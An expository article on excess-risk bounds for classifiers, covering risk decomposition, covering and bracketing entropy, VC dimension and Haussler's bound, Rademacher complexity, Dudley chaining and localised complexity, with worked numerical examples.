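# Excess-risk bounds for learned classifiers: localised concentration, entropy conditions and Lorentz norms

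## Risk, excess risk and the error of learning from a sample

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule fitted to past examples will work on new ones. Its simplest problem is binary classification, where every case has one of two labels. For example, a bank may want to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, or a mail provider whether a message is spam. A learning method takes past cases with known labels and produces a classifier, a function that assigns a label to each new case.

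Some of a classifier's mistakes are unavoidable. Two applicants can submit identical forms and behave differently afterwards, so no function of the form classifies both correctly. The excess risk of a classifier is its error rate minus the lowest error rate attainable by any rule. It comes from having a finite sample, searching a limited set of rules, and searching imperfectly. Most of the theory consists of upper bounds on the excess risk and arguments about how fast it falls as the sample grows.

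### The best possible classifier

The input is $X$ and the label $Y$ is 0 or 1. The theory assumes that the sample consists of $n$ independent draws of $(X,Y)$ from an unknown probability distribution $P$, and that new cases come from the same $P$. Without some such link, the sample could not support any guarantee about new cases.

A classifier $h$ has risk $R(h) = P(h(X) \neq Y)$, its probability of error on a fresh example. Its empirical risk $R_n(h)$ is the fraction of the $n$ sample points that it gets wrong. Both are averages of the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. We can compute $R_n(h)$ from the sample, but not $R(h)$, because it depends on the unknown distribution $P$.

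Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of label 1 given the input $x$. Predicting the more likely label at each $x$ minimises the risk, so the Bayes classifier $h^*$ predicts 1 exactly when $\eta(x) \ge 1/2$. Its risk, the Bayes risk, is $E[\min(\eta(X), 1-\eta(X))]$.

How much worse is some other classifier $h$? Fix an input $x$. Predicting 1 there gives an error with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and predicting 0 gives one with probability $\eta(x)$. If $h$ and $h^*$ agree at $x$, the difference in error is zero. If they disagree, $h$ has picked the less likely label, and the difference is the larger of the two probabilities minus the smaller, which is $|2\eta(x)-1|$. Averaging over $X$ gives

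$$R(h) - R(h^*) = E\big[\,|2\eta(X)-1|\;\mathbf{1}\{h(X)\neq h^*(X)\}\,\big].$$

Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier raises the conditional probability of error by 0.8 where $\eta = 0.9$, but by only 0.02 where $\eta = 0.51$. Since this increase never exceeds 1, excess risk is at most the probability of disagreement. However, a classifier with very small excess risk can still differ from $h^*$ over a large region if $\eta$ stays near 1/2 there.

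### Four quantities with similar names

A learning procedure picks a classifier $\hat h$ from some class $\mathcal F$, say all linear rules or all networks of a given shape. Let $h_{\mathcal F}$ be the member of $\mathcal F$ with the lowest risk. Then there are four differences that are easy to confuse:

- the generalisation gap, $R(\hat h) - R_n(\hat h)$;
- the empirical excess risk, $R_n(\hat h) - R_n(h_{\mathcal F})$;
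- the excess risk over the best in the class, $R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal F})$;
- the excess risk over Bayes, $R(\hat h) - R(h^*)$.

Papers differ in the baseline they use for excess risk. Van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, measures it relative to the best function in the class, while Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, measure it relative to the best of all functions. Ko, Suh and Huo (2023), in *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers*, define both and call the class version "approximate excess risk".

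The numbers can be far apart, as a small example shows. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, with $\eta = 0.9$ for $x \ge 0.4$ and $\eta = 0.1$ for $x < 0.4$. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 when $x \ge 0.4$ and 0 otherwise, and its risk is 0.10. Suppose a sample of 1,000 points has 430 points labelled 0, and 100 points carry the less likely label for their position.

A memorising classifier copies $h^*$ except on a tiny interval around each of those 100 points, where it predicts the label in the sample. The intervals contain no other sample point and have total probability 0.001. Both this classifier and $h^*$ belong to the class of finite unions of intervals. We compare the memorising classifier with "always 1", the better member of the class containing only the two constant rules.

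| | Memorising classifier | "Always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk | 0 | 0.43 |
| Risk | 0.1008 | 0.42 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.1008 | −0.01 |
| Empirical excess risk | −0.10 | 0 |
| Excess risk over the class | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Excess risk over Bayes | 0.0008 | 0.32 |

The memorising classifier is nearly optimal despite the large gap between its training error and its risk. Its training error of zero is a very poor estimate of its risk, but by the identity above its spikes add only $0.8 \times 0.001$ to that risk. "Always 1" is a bad classifier even though it has almost no gap.

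The first column has a counterpart in practice. Bartlett and colleagues point to deep networks that fit noisy training data almost perfectly and still predict well, and conjecture that such a network splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. In the toy case, though, the good classifier came from someone who already knew $h^*$. The same class contains a classifier that also matches all 1,000 labels, so its empirical risk is zero too, but it contradicts $h^*$ nearly everywhere else and has risk close to 0.9. In *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi use a perverse classifier of this kind to argue that the class needs restricting, or that complicated members need a penalty.

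### Where the error comes from

An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a member $\hat h$ of $\mathcal F$ with the smallest empirical risk. In practice the training algorithm may stop at some other classifier, $\tilde h$. Its excess risk over Bayes is a sum of three terms:

$$R(\tilde h) - R(h^*) = \underbrace{R(h_{\mathcal F}) - R(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde h) - R(\hat h)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

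Approximation error depends on the class, not on the sample. For "always 1" it accounts for the whole 0.32. Estimation error is the increase in risk from choosing a classifier using the sample instead of $P$. Enlarging the class can lower the approximation error but never raise it, and it usually raises the estimation error. The optimisation term can be negative, since an algorithm that misses the empirical minimum may return a classifier with lower risk than the empirical minimiser.

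Estimation error is the part that yields to general theorems, and the proofs start from one elementary inequality. Add and subtract empirical risks:

$$R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal F}) = [R(\hat h) - R_n(\hat h)] + [R_n(\hat h) - R_n(h_{\mathcal F})] + [R_n(h_{\mathcal F}) - R(h_{\mathcal F})].$$

The middle bracket is the empirical excess risk, which is never positive for an ERM, so dropping it can only increase the right-hand side. Write $\ell_h$ for the 0-1 loss of $h$ as a function of the example, $P\ell_h$ for its true mean and $P_n\ell_h$ for its sample average. What is left is what van der Laan calls the basic inequality:

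$$R(\hat h) - R(h_{\mathcal F}) \le (P_n - P)(\ell_{h_{\mathcal F}} - \ell_{\hat h}).$$

The inequality holds for every sample, not only with high probability. Its right-hand side is one value of an empirical process, the family of differences between the sample average and true mean of each function in a class. The function in this case is a loss difference, which is zero wherever the two classifiers agree. If the training algorithm ends with an empirical risk $\varepsilon$ above the minimum, the inequality still holds with $\varepsilon$ added to the right-hand side.

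The inequality can be very loose. For the memorising classifier, the right-hand side is 0.1008, while the true excess risk is 0.0008. The difference of 0.10 is exactly the bracketed term dropped in the proof.

### The simplest bound

To use the basic inequality one has to control a fluctuation at $\hat h$, and $\hat h$ itself depends on the sample. For a classifier fixed in advance there is no such problem. Its empirical risk is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

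$$P\big(|R_n(h) - R(h)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

This does not cover a classifier that someone chose after seeing the data. The crude remedy is to demand that the bound hold for all members of the class at once. If $\mathcal F$ has $N$ members, the probability that at least one of them deviates by more than $t$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2Ne^{-2nt^2}$. (This step is the union bound.) Setting that equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every member satisfies

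$$|R_n(h) - R(h)| \le t = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The basic inequality contains two such deviations, one at $\hat h$ and one at $h_{\mathcal F}$, so the excess risk of the ERM over the best classifier in the class is at most $2t$.

With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, $t \approx 0.023$, and the risk of the ERM is within 0.046 of that of the best classifier in the class. For one classifier fixed beforehand, $t$ would be about 0.014, so choosing among a thousand less than doubles it. A million classifiers would raise $t$ only to about 0.030, because $N$ enters through its logarithm. Reducing the bound by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many examples.

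Bousquet and colleagues list the places where this argument is loose. Hoeffding's inequality uses only that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and ignores its variance. The union bound ignores the dependence between the classifiers' errors, though two similar classifiers mostly fail on the same sample points. The largest deviation in the class may also occur at a classifier that the ERM would never pick.

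Sharpening the first two steps improves constants and the dependence on $N$ but cannot improve the rate in $n$. A single classifier with risk 0.1 has an empirical risk that fluctuates with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/n}$, which is 0.003 at $n = 10{,}000$. The largest deviation over a class is at least as large as the deviation of any one member, so a bound on it is of order $n^{-1/2}$ at best, unless every member has risk 0 or 1.

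The excess risk can shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$ because it depends on the difference between two classifiers' losses, in which their shared mistakes cancel. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of inputs, their average loss difference over $n$ examples has standard deviation at most $\sqrt{0.01/n}$, which is 0.001 for $n = 10{,}000$. If the ERM disagrees less and less with the best classifier as $n$ grows, this fluctuation shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Fast rates, meaning excess-risk rates better than $n^{-1/2}$, come from exploiting this.

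Some assumption is necessary for a rate faster than $n^{-1/2}$, because no faster rate is possible for the worst distributions. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, recall the classical result in terms of the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, the best guarantee that holds uniformly over all distributions is of order $n^{-1/2}$. If it is infinite, no uniform guarantee tends to zero.

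### Replacing the 0-1 loss

The ERM of the 0-1 loss is often impractical to compute. Bartlett and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known efficient method works on every sample. The 0-1 loss is also flat almost everywhere, so its gradient doesn't show how to reduce it. Practitioners therefore train a real-valued score $f(x)$, predict 1 where the score is at least zero, and minimise a surrogate loss. With $t = (2y-1)f(x)$, which is positive when the score has the right sign, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$ and the hinge loss is $\max(0, 1-t)$.

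For some surrogate losses, called classification-calibrated, a small surrogate excess risk forces a small 0-1 excess risk. Ko and colleagues give the standard argument, which again considers one input at a time. At an input with $\eta = 0.9$, the expected logistic loss is lowest, at 0.325, when the score is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, which is positive. For scores of the wrong sign, the expected loss is lowest near zero, where it approaches $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, so a wrong prediction adds at least 0.368 to the surrogate loss. At $\eta = 0.6$ it adds at least 0.020, and the minimum addition is zero only at $\eta = 1/2$, where either label is equally good. A classifier that is often wrong at inputs where $\eta$ is far from $1/2$ must therefore have a large surrogate excess risk. Both excess risks are measured against the best of all functions, so the result doesn't help a class that approximates the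 ideal score badly. The exact relation between the two excess risks matters for neural networks.

### No rate holds for every distribution

The finite-class bound assumes nothing about $P$ beyond independent sampling, but guaranteeing a rate of convergence to the Bayes risk requires further assumptions. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved that for any learning rule, any Bayes risk strictly between 0 and 1/2 and any sequence $\varepsilon_n$ tending to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution with that Bayes risk for which the rule's risk exceeds it by more than $\varepsilon_n$ for infinitely many $n$.

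An example with a fixed sample size shows the obstacle. Let $X$ be uniform on a million points, and fix the label of each point by a coin toss before sampling. The label is then a function of $X$, so the Bayes risk is zero. A sample of 10,000 leaves at least 99% of the points unseen, and it carries no information about their labels. Averaged over the coin tosses, any rule therefore has risk of at least about 0.495, so for each rule there is at least one labelling that gives a risk that high.

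The bound for 1,000 classifiers still holds here, and the ERM's risk is within 0.046 of the lowest risk among the thousand. But nearly all classifiers fixed before the coin tosses have risk close to 1/2, so the guarantee is useless, and the failure is entirely due to approximation error.

A weaker kind of guarantee holds without assumptions if excess risk is measured from the best in a fixed class and the constants in the rate may depend on $P$. Hanneke and Moran prove that the best attainable rate in this setting is one of four: $e^{-n}$, which occurs exactly when the class is finite with at least two members; $e^{-o(n)}$, slightly slower than exponential; $o(n^{-1/2})$, faster than $n^{-1/2}$ by an unspecified margin; or arbitrarily slow. For ERM, Hanneke and Xu (2025) find three possible rates in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*: $e^{-n}$, $o(n^{-1/2})$ and arbitrarily slow.

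These rates are far faster than $n^{-1/2}$, but their unknown constants can make them useless at a given sample size. Suppose the second-best of the thousand classifiers is worse than the best by a margin $\Delta$. The ERM picks the wrong one only if some empirical risk is off by at least $\Delta/2$, which has probability at most $2000\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. At $n = 10{,}000$ this bound is below 0.01 for $\Delta = 0.05$, but for $\Delta = 0.01$ it is above 1,000, which is too large to be informative.

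We can therefore turn a rate of convergence to the Bayes risk into a sample size only if we specify the distributions it covers. The usual restrictions limit the complexity of the Bayes classifier and the probability that $\eta(X)$ is close to 1/2.

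## Covering numbers and entropy as measures of the size of a class

The finite-class bound grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers, so it is infinite for an infinite class, even one as simple as all possible cut-offs on a credit score. But two cut-offs that classify almost every applicant the same way have almost the same risk, so there is little reason to count both. The standard approach is to count classifiers only up to a tolerance.

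Given a distance between functions and a radius $\varepsilon$, the covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ of a class is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that together contain it, and the entropy is $\log N(\varepsilon)$. For classifiers the natural distance is the probability of disagreement, $P(f\neq g)$. Each classifier corresponds to the set of inputs where it predicts 1, so this distance is also the probability of the symmetric difference of the two sets, which consists of the inputs that lie in exactly one of them.

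Sometimes it is easier to count points that are far apart. The packing number $D(\varepsilon)$ is the largest number of members of the class, any two of which are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. Giné and Koltchinskii (2006) recall in *Concentration Inequalities and Asymptotic Results for Ratio Type Empirical Processes* that $N(\varepsilon)\le D(\varepsilon)\le N(\varepsilon/2)$, so the two counts are interchangeable up to a factor of two in the radius.

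Threshold classifiers predict 1 when $x\ge t$. If $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the distance between thresholds $s$ and $t$ is $|s-t|$, so a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ covers an interval of thresholds of length $2\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, 50 balls cover the class, and the entropy is $\log 50\approx 3.9$.

### The same class can be small or infinite

Suppose we measure distance by the largest difference at any input (the sup norm). Two different threshold classifiers always disagree at some input, so their distance is 1 however close their thresholds are, and no finite number of balls with radius below 1/2 covers the class. Sup-norm entropy is useful for continuous functions but generally not for classifiers.

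A distance based on $P$ has the opposite defect, since it ignores everything that has probability zero. For example, suppose $X$ is still uniform and the class contains the classifiers that predict 1 on some finite set of inputs and 0 elsewhere. Each agrees with "always 0" with probability one, so a single ball covers the class at every radius and the entropy is zero. Yet for any sample, the classifier that predicts 1 exactly at the sample points labelled 1 fits perfectly. Entropy under $P$ therefore can't control the gap between training error and risk over a whole class. It does support a different algorithm, which minimises the empirical risk over only the centres of the balls, a finite class. *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression* (Zhivotovskiy, 2017) analyses this algorithm.

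To control the whole class, a proof needs some grip on the sample. One option is to measure distance on the sample itself, by

$$\|f-g\|_n=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(Z_i)-g(Z_i))^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $Z_i=(X_i,Y_i)$ is the $i$th example. This is the $L_2$ distance under the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts mass $1/n$ on each example. The resulting entropy is random. Uniform entropy removes the randomness by taking the largest value of $\log N(\varepsilon, L_2(Q))$ over all distributions $Q$. It applies to every sample, and nobody has to know $P$ to compute it.

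Bracketing entropy keeps $P$ but asks for more than closeness. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions $l\le u$ with $P(u-l)\le\varepsilon$, and it contains every function that lies between them at all inputs. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets that contain the class. The order between the functions gives a proof something that a ball doesn't. If $g$ lies in the bracket, then $Pg\le Pl+\varepsilon$ and, on every sample, $P_ng\ge P_nl$. Hence

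$$(P-P_n)g\le \varepsilon+(P-P_n)l,$$

and a supremum over infinitely many functions becomes a maximum over finitely many lower functions. Zhivotovskiy uses a version of this step to bound deviations without any random signs, a device that other proofs need and that is explained below.

The class of finite sets has an infinite $\varepsilon$-bracketing number for every $\varepsilon<1$. If an $\varepsilon$-bracket contains a finite set, its lower function can exceed zero only on that set, which has probability zero, so its upper function can reach 1 only on a set of probability at most $\varepsilon$. Given $N$ such brackets, we can choose an input for each one where its upper function is below 1. The finite set of these inputs lies in none of the brackets.

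For regions under a curve, by contrast, $P$-based entropy is informative and uniform entropy is not. Suppose the input is a point $(x,y)$ in the unit square and the classifier predicts 1 when $y\le g(x)$, where $g$ takes values in $[0,1]$ and has slope at most 1. Rounding $g$ down to a multiple of $h$ at the grid points $0,h,2h,\dots$ gives a path that rises one level, falls one level or stays the same at each step. There are at most $(1/h+1)\,3^{1/h}$ such paths, and two curves with the same path differ by at most $2h$. Under a uniform $P$, the entropy at radius $2h$ is therefore of order $1/h$. Shifting a curve up and down by $2h$ gives a bracket, so the bracketing entropy has the same order.

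Suppose $k$ points are evenly spaced at height 1/2. A curve can include or exclude each point by making a small tent upward or downward there, so all $2^k$ labellings are possible. If $Q$ puts equal mass on the points, the number of balls of radius 1/4 needed to cover these labellings grows exponentially with $k$. Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, the uniform entropy is infinite.

For uniform $P$ and small $\varepsilon$, the orders of the entropies are:

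| Class | Covering, under $P$ | Bracketing, under $P$ | Uniform | Sup norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | infinite |
| Finite sets | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Regions under a curve of slope at most 1 | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | infinite | infinite |

### VC dimension and Haussler's bound

A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set it shatters. A threshold can label one point either way, but it can't label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0, so thresholds have $d=1$. Half-space classifiers, which split $\mathbb R^D$ along a hyperplane, have $d=D+1$ (Duchi and Seiler, 2019). In the plane, a line can separate the corners of a triangle in every way, but no set of four points can be shattered.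 Either one point lies in the triangle formed by the other three, and no line separates it from them, or the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

Finite VC dimension matters because, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $\sum_{i\le d}\binom{n}{i}\le (en/d)^d$ labellings of $n\ge d$ points. For example, lines in the plane can label 100 points in at most 166,751 of the about $10^{30}$ conceivable ways.

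This count bounds the covering number under every distribution, by a short argument in *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017). Take $M$ members of the class at mutual distances above $\varepsilon$ and draw $m=\lceil 2\log M/\varepsilon\rceil$ random points. A given pair agrees on all of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le M^{-2}$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so with positive probability the $M$ members label the points in $M$ different ways. The count then gives $M\le(em/d)^d$, and solving for $M$ gives a bound of order $(\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon))^d$.

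Haussler removed the logarithm in *Sphere Packing Numbers for Subsets of the Boolean n-Cube* (1991). Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy (2017), in *When are epsilon-nets small?*, state the bound as

$$D(\varepsilon)\le e(d+1)\Big(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon}\Big)^d$$

and prove it with a learning algorithm. For noiseless labels there is a deterministic algorithm whose expected error after $n$ examples is at most $d/(n+1)$. With $n=2d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ examples, its output is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true classifier with probability at least $1-\delta$. If all members are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, only one can be that close to the output. The output depends only on how the true classifier labels the sample, so the number of members is at most the expected number of labellings divided by $1-\delta$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma and the choice $\delta=d/(d+1)$ finish the proof.

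The exponent $d$ cannot be reduced in general. Cutting $[0,1]$ into $d$ equal intervals and using a separate threshold in each gives a class of VC dimension $d$. Comparing volumes shows that covering this class under the uniform distribution takes at least $(1/(2e\varepsilon))^d$ balls.

For half-spaces in the plane, Haussler's bound gives an entropy of at most 21.3 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 28.2 at $\varepsilon=0.001$, for every $P$. For the regions under a curve, the path count gives 225 and about 2,200 at the same radii. When the VC dimension is finite, Haussler's bound grows by a constant amount each time the radius shrinks tenfold. The entropy of neural networks with a fixed number of bounded weights also grows logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$.

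Haussler's cover may depend on the points, which is harmless when the sample is fixed. In online prediction, inputs arrive one at a time, so Shao and Tao (2026), in *A Sharp Dynamic Haussler Lemma*, require a finite set of predictors fixed in advance, each of which may use the inputs seen so far. For thresholds, the number of predictors needed at any fixed error below 1/4 grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The Littlestone dimension, which governs this problem, is infinite for thresholds. When it is a finite number $L$, Shao and Tao prove that $(C/\varepsilon)^L$ predictors are enough for error $\varepsilon$ on a sequence of any length, where $C$ is a universal constant.

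### Smooth boundaries, and why ρ becomes 2ρ

The path count extends to smoother curves and more inputs. Suppose the input $X$ has $D$ coordinates, and the class consists of the regions where the last coordinate is at most a function $g$ of the others. Let $g$ have Hölder smoothness $s$ (roughly, $s$ bounded derivatives). According to van der Laan, the set of such functions has sup-norm entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-(D-1)/s}$. If $X$ has a bounded density, the probability of the symmetric difference of two regions is at most a constant times the largest gap between their boundaries, so the class has entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$, with $\rho=(D-1)/s$. Slope-limited curves in the plane have $D=2$ and $s=1$, so $\rho=1$.

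That exponent belongs to the symmetric-difference distance, while chaining, described below, works with $L_2$ distances. For the indicator functions of two sets $A$ and $B$, the difference is 0 or ±1, so

$$\|\mathbf 1_A-\mathbf 1_B\|_{L_2(P)}^2=P(A\,\triangle\,B).$$

An $L_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is a symmetric-difference ball of radius $\varepsilon^2$, so entropy $\varepsilon^{-\rho}$ in the symmetric difference becomes $(\varepsilon^2)^{-\rho}=\varepsilon^{-2\rho}$ in $L_2$. Switching to $L_2$ therefore doubles the exponent for a class with polynomial entropy, but only doubles a logarithm for a VC class.

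Tables of entropies usually list functions rather than sets. The curves $g$, as regression functions, have $L_2$ exponent $(D-1)/s$, while the regions beneath them, as classifiers, have $L_2$ exponent $2(D-1)/s$. Using the first exponent in a classification bound gives a rate that is too fast.

### Random signs

To bound the right-hand side of the basic inequality, we need the expected size of $\sup_{g}(P-P_n)g$ over a class $\mathcal G$, which for classification consists of loss differences. The mean $Pg$ is unknown, and symmetrisation removes it from the bound.

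The lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* describe the main device, a second independent sample $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$ that exists only in the proof. Its average $P_n'g$ has expectation $Pg$. Replacing $Pg$ by $P_n'g$ and moving the expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result. The difference is now an average of terms $g(Z_i')-g(Z_i)$. Swapping $Z_i$ with $Z_i'$ changes the sign of a term but not the joint distribution, so we may multiply each term by an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability 1/2 each. Splitting the sum in two gives

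$$E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}(P-P_n)g\le 2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G),\qquad \mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)=E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(Z_i).$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)$ measures how well the class can match pure noise. The finite sets match it perfectly, because we can always choose the set of sample points with sign $+1$, which makes the average about 1/2 for every $n$. Thresholds match it badly, because their best match is the largest partial sum of a random walk divided by $n$, roughly $0.8/\sqrt n$.

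Once we fix the sample, only the values $g(Z_1),\dots,g(Z_n)$ matter, so we measure distance in the empirical norm $\|\cdot\|_n$. The signed average of a single function $g$ has mean zero, standard deviation $\|g\|_n/\sqrt n$ and tails no heavier than Gaussian, so the expected maximum of these averages over $N$ functions with $\|g\|_n\le b$ is at most $b\sqrt{2\log N/n}$.

### Chaining

Chaining approximates each function in stages, and each stage's contribution to the bound scales with the size of the correction made there. This uses the fact that many centres of a fine cover lie close together, so their signed averages are almost equal. Covering the class at one small radius, applying the finite-maximum bound to the centres and accepting the remaining error ignores this closeness.

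Let $b$ be the largest $\|g\|_n$ in the class, and let $\alpha_j=2^{-j}b$. For each $j$, take a smallest cover at radius $\alpha_j$ in the empirical $L_2$ distance, and let $\pi_jg$ be the centre nearest to $g$. At $j=0$ the zero function alone is a cover. Then

$$g=\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\pi_jg-\pi_{j-1}g)+(g-\pi_Jg).$$

By the triangle inequality, the link $\pi_jg-\pi_{j-1}g$ has norm at most $\alpha_j+\alpha_{j-1}=3\alpha_j$. The class may be infinite, but stage $j$ has at most $N(\alpha_j)N(\alpha_{j-1})\le N(\alpha_j)^2$ different links. The finite maximum therefore bounds its contribution by

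$$3\alpha_j\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(\alpha_j)^2}{n}}=6\alpha_j\sqrt{\frac{\log N(\alpha_j)}{n}}.$$

The leftover $g-\pi_Jg$ contributes at most $\alpha_J$. Since $\alpha_j=2(\alpha_j-\alpha_{j+1})$ and covering numbers grow as the radius shrinks, each stage is at most $12/\sqrt n$ times the integral of $\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}$ from $\alpha_{j+1}$ to $\alpha_j$. Adding the stages gives Dudley's entropy integral, in the truncated form of Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*. For a fixed sample and any $\alpha\ge0$, the expected supremum over the signs is at most

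$$4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{b}\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon.$$

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) proved Dudley's theorem in the proof checker Lean 4. An AI agent wrote the formal steps from human plans.

For thresholds, the entropy integral converges down to $\alpha=0$ and gives a bound of a constant over $\sqrt n$, which is the right order. The finite maximum over all $n+1$ labellings gives $\sqrt{2\log(n+1)/n}$, which has an extra logarithmic factor but is smaller at any sample size that occurs in practice. At $n=10{,}000$ the entropy integral gives about 0.1 and the finite maximum gives 0.043, while the true value is about 0.008. Chaining therefore improves only the rate here, and the gain is larger for richer classes.

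### Where the integral diverges

Suppose that the $L_2$ entropy is $A\varepsilon^{-p}$. Stage $j$ then contributes in proportion to $2^{-j}\cdot 2^{jp/2}$. Below $p=2$ these terms shrink geometrically, so the coarse stages dominate and the sum converges:

$$\int_0^b\sqrt A\,\varepsilon^{-p/2}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{\sqrt A\,b^{1-p/2}}{1-p/2}.$$

The Rademacher complexity is then of order $n^{-1/2}$, as it is for a VC class. Giné and Koltchinskii give an example with $p=1$ that uses independent sets $A_k$ of probability 1/2 and takes the function $\mathbf 1_{A_k}/\log k$ for each large $k$. All but about the first $e^{1/\varepsilon}$ functions are smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the entropy is about $1/\varepsilon$.

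At $p=2$ all stages contribute equally, and the integral diverges logarithmically. Stopping the integral at $\alpha=n^{-1/2}$ gives a bound of order $\log n/\sqrt n$. When $p>2$ the contributions grow from each stage to the next, so the finest corrections dominate. Balancing $\alpha$ against the truncated integral gives $\alpha=n^{-1/p}$ and a bound of order $n^{-1/p}$.

For classifiers $p=2\rho$, so the integral converges when $\rho<1$. For regions with smooth boundaries, this means $s>D-1$. Two derivatives are enough in the plane, but with ten inputs the boundary's smoothness must exceed nine. For $\rho=2$ the bound is $n^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 at $n=10{,}000$ before constants. The slower bound does not by itself show that empirical risk minimisation converges more slowly.

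The integral above does not apply directly to regions with smooth boundaries, because it uses entropy on the sample and the uniform entropy of these regions is infinite. A longer chaining argument uses brackets under $P$ and gives an integral of the same form, so the exponents carry over.

### Stopping at the radius of a neighbourhood

The chain starts with the zero function at radius $b$, the size of the largest function in the class. If we consider only small functions, the chain starts at a smaller radius, so the integral has a smaller upper limit. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Kolmogorov's chaining method. Dudley's entropy integral* prove a bound that holds for all functions at once, where the integral for each function runs only up to that function's distance from zero.

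Let $\mathcal G(r)$ contain the functions in $\mathcal G$ with $Pg^2\le r$. For a loss difference $g=\ell_h-\ell_{h_{\mathcal F}}$, the square is 1 where the two classifiers disagree and 0 elsewhere. The neighbourhood $\mathcal G(r)$ thus consists of the classifiers that disagree with the best one in the class with probability at most $r$. Its radius under $P$ is $\sqrt r$, but the chain runs on the sample, where the radius may be larger. Giné and Koltchinskii handle this with an inequality of Talagrand. The expected value of the largest $P_ng^2$ is at most $r$ plus eight times the Rademacher complexity of the neighbourhood (taken with absolute values, for functions bounded by 1). The unknown complexity then appears on both sides of the bound, and solving for it gives, in van der Laan's form,

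$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G(r))\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\,J(\sqrt r)\Big(1+\frac{J(\sqrt r)}{\sqrt n\,r}\Big).$$

Here $J(\delta)$ is the largest value over all $Q$ of $\int_0^\delta\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon,L_2(Q))}\,d\varepsilon$. The bracket is at most 2 when $J(\sqrt r)\le\sqrt n\,r$, so it matters only in very small neighbourhoods.

For a VC class, Haussler's bound at radius $\varepsilon^2$ gives an $L_2$ entropy of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The integral up to $\sqrt r$ is of order $\sqrt{d\,r\log(1/r)}$, and

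$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G(r))\le C\sqrt{\frac{d\,r\log(1/r)}{n}}$$

for small $r$ down to order $(d/n)\log(n/d)$. With $d=3$ and $n=10{,}000$, the expression without its constant is 0.0037 at $r=0.01$. Over the whole class the corresponding figure is $\sqrt{d/n}=0.017$.

The logarithm is sometimes unnecessary. Giné and Koltchinskii's version replaces $\log(1/r)$ by a term that depends on the envelope of the neighbourhood, the smallest function that dominates all its members. Thresholds within distance $r$ of a given $t_0$ differ from it only between $t_0-r$ and $t_0+r$, a region of probability $2r$. The envelope is therefore hardly larger than one member, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{r/n}$. But the intervals of length at most $r$ together cover all of $[0,1]$, and for them the logarithm is necessary. Giné and Koltchinskii prove a matching lower bound for classes whose entropy at the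 scale of the neighbourhood is as large as their upper bound allows.

With polynomial entropy $A\varepsilon^{-2\rho}$ in $L_2$ and $\rho<1$, the integral up to $\sqrt r$ gives

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G(r))\le \frac{C}{1-\rho}\sqrt{\frac An}\;r^{(1-\rho)/2},$$

provided that $r$ is at least of order $n^{-1/(1+\rho)}$. When $r$ shrinks by a factor of 100, the bound for a VC class shrinks by nearly 10, but at $\rho=1/2$ this one shrinks only by 3.2. As $\rho$ approaches 1 the gain disappears. Above 1 the fine stages dominate the chain, so starting it lower saves almost nothing.

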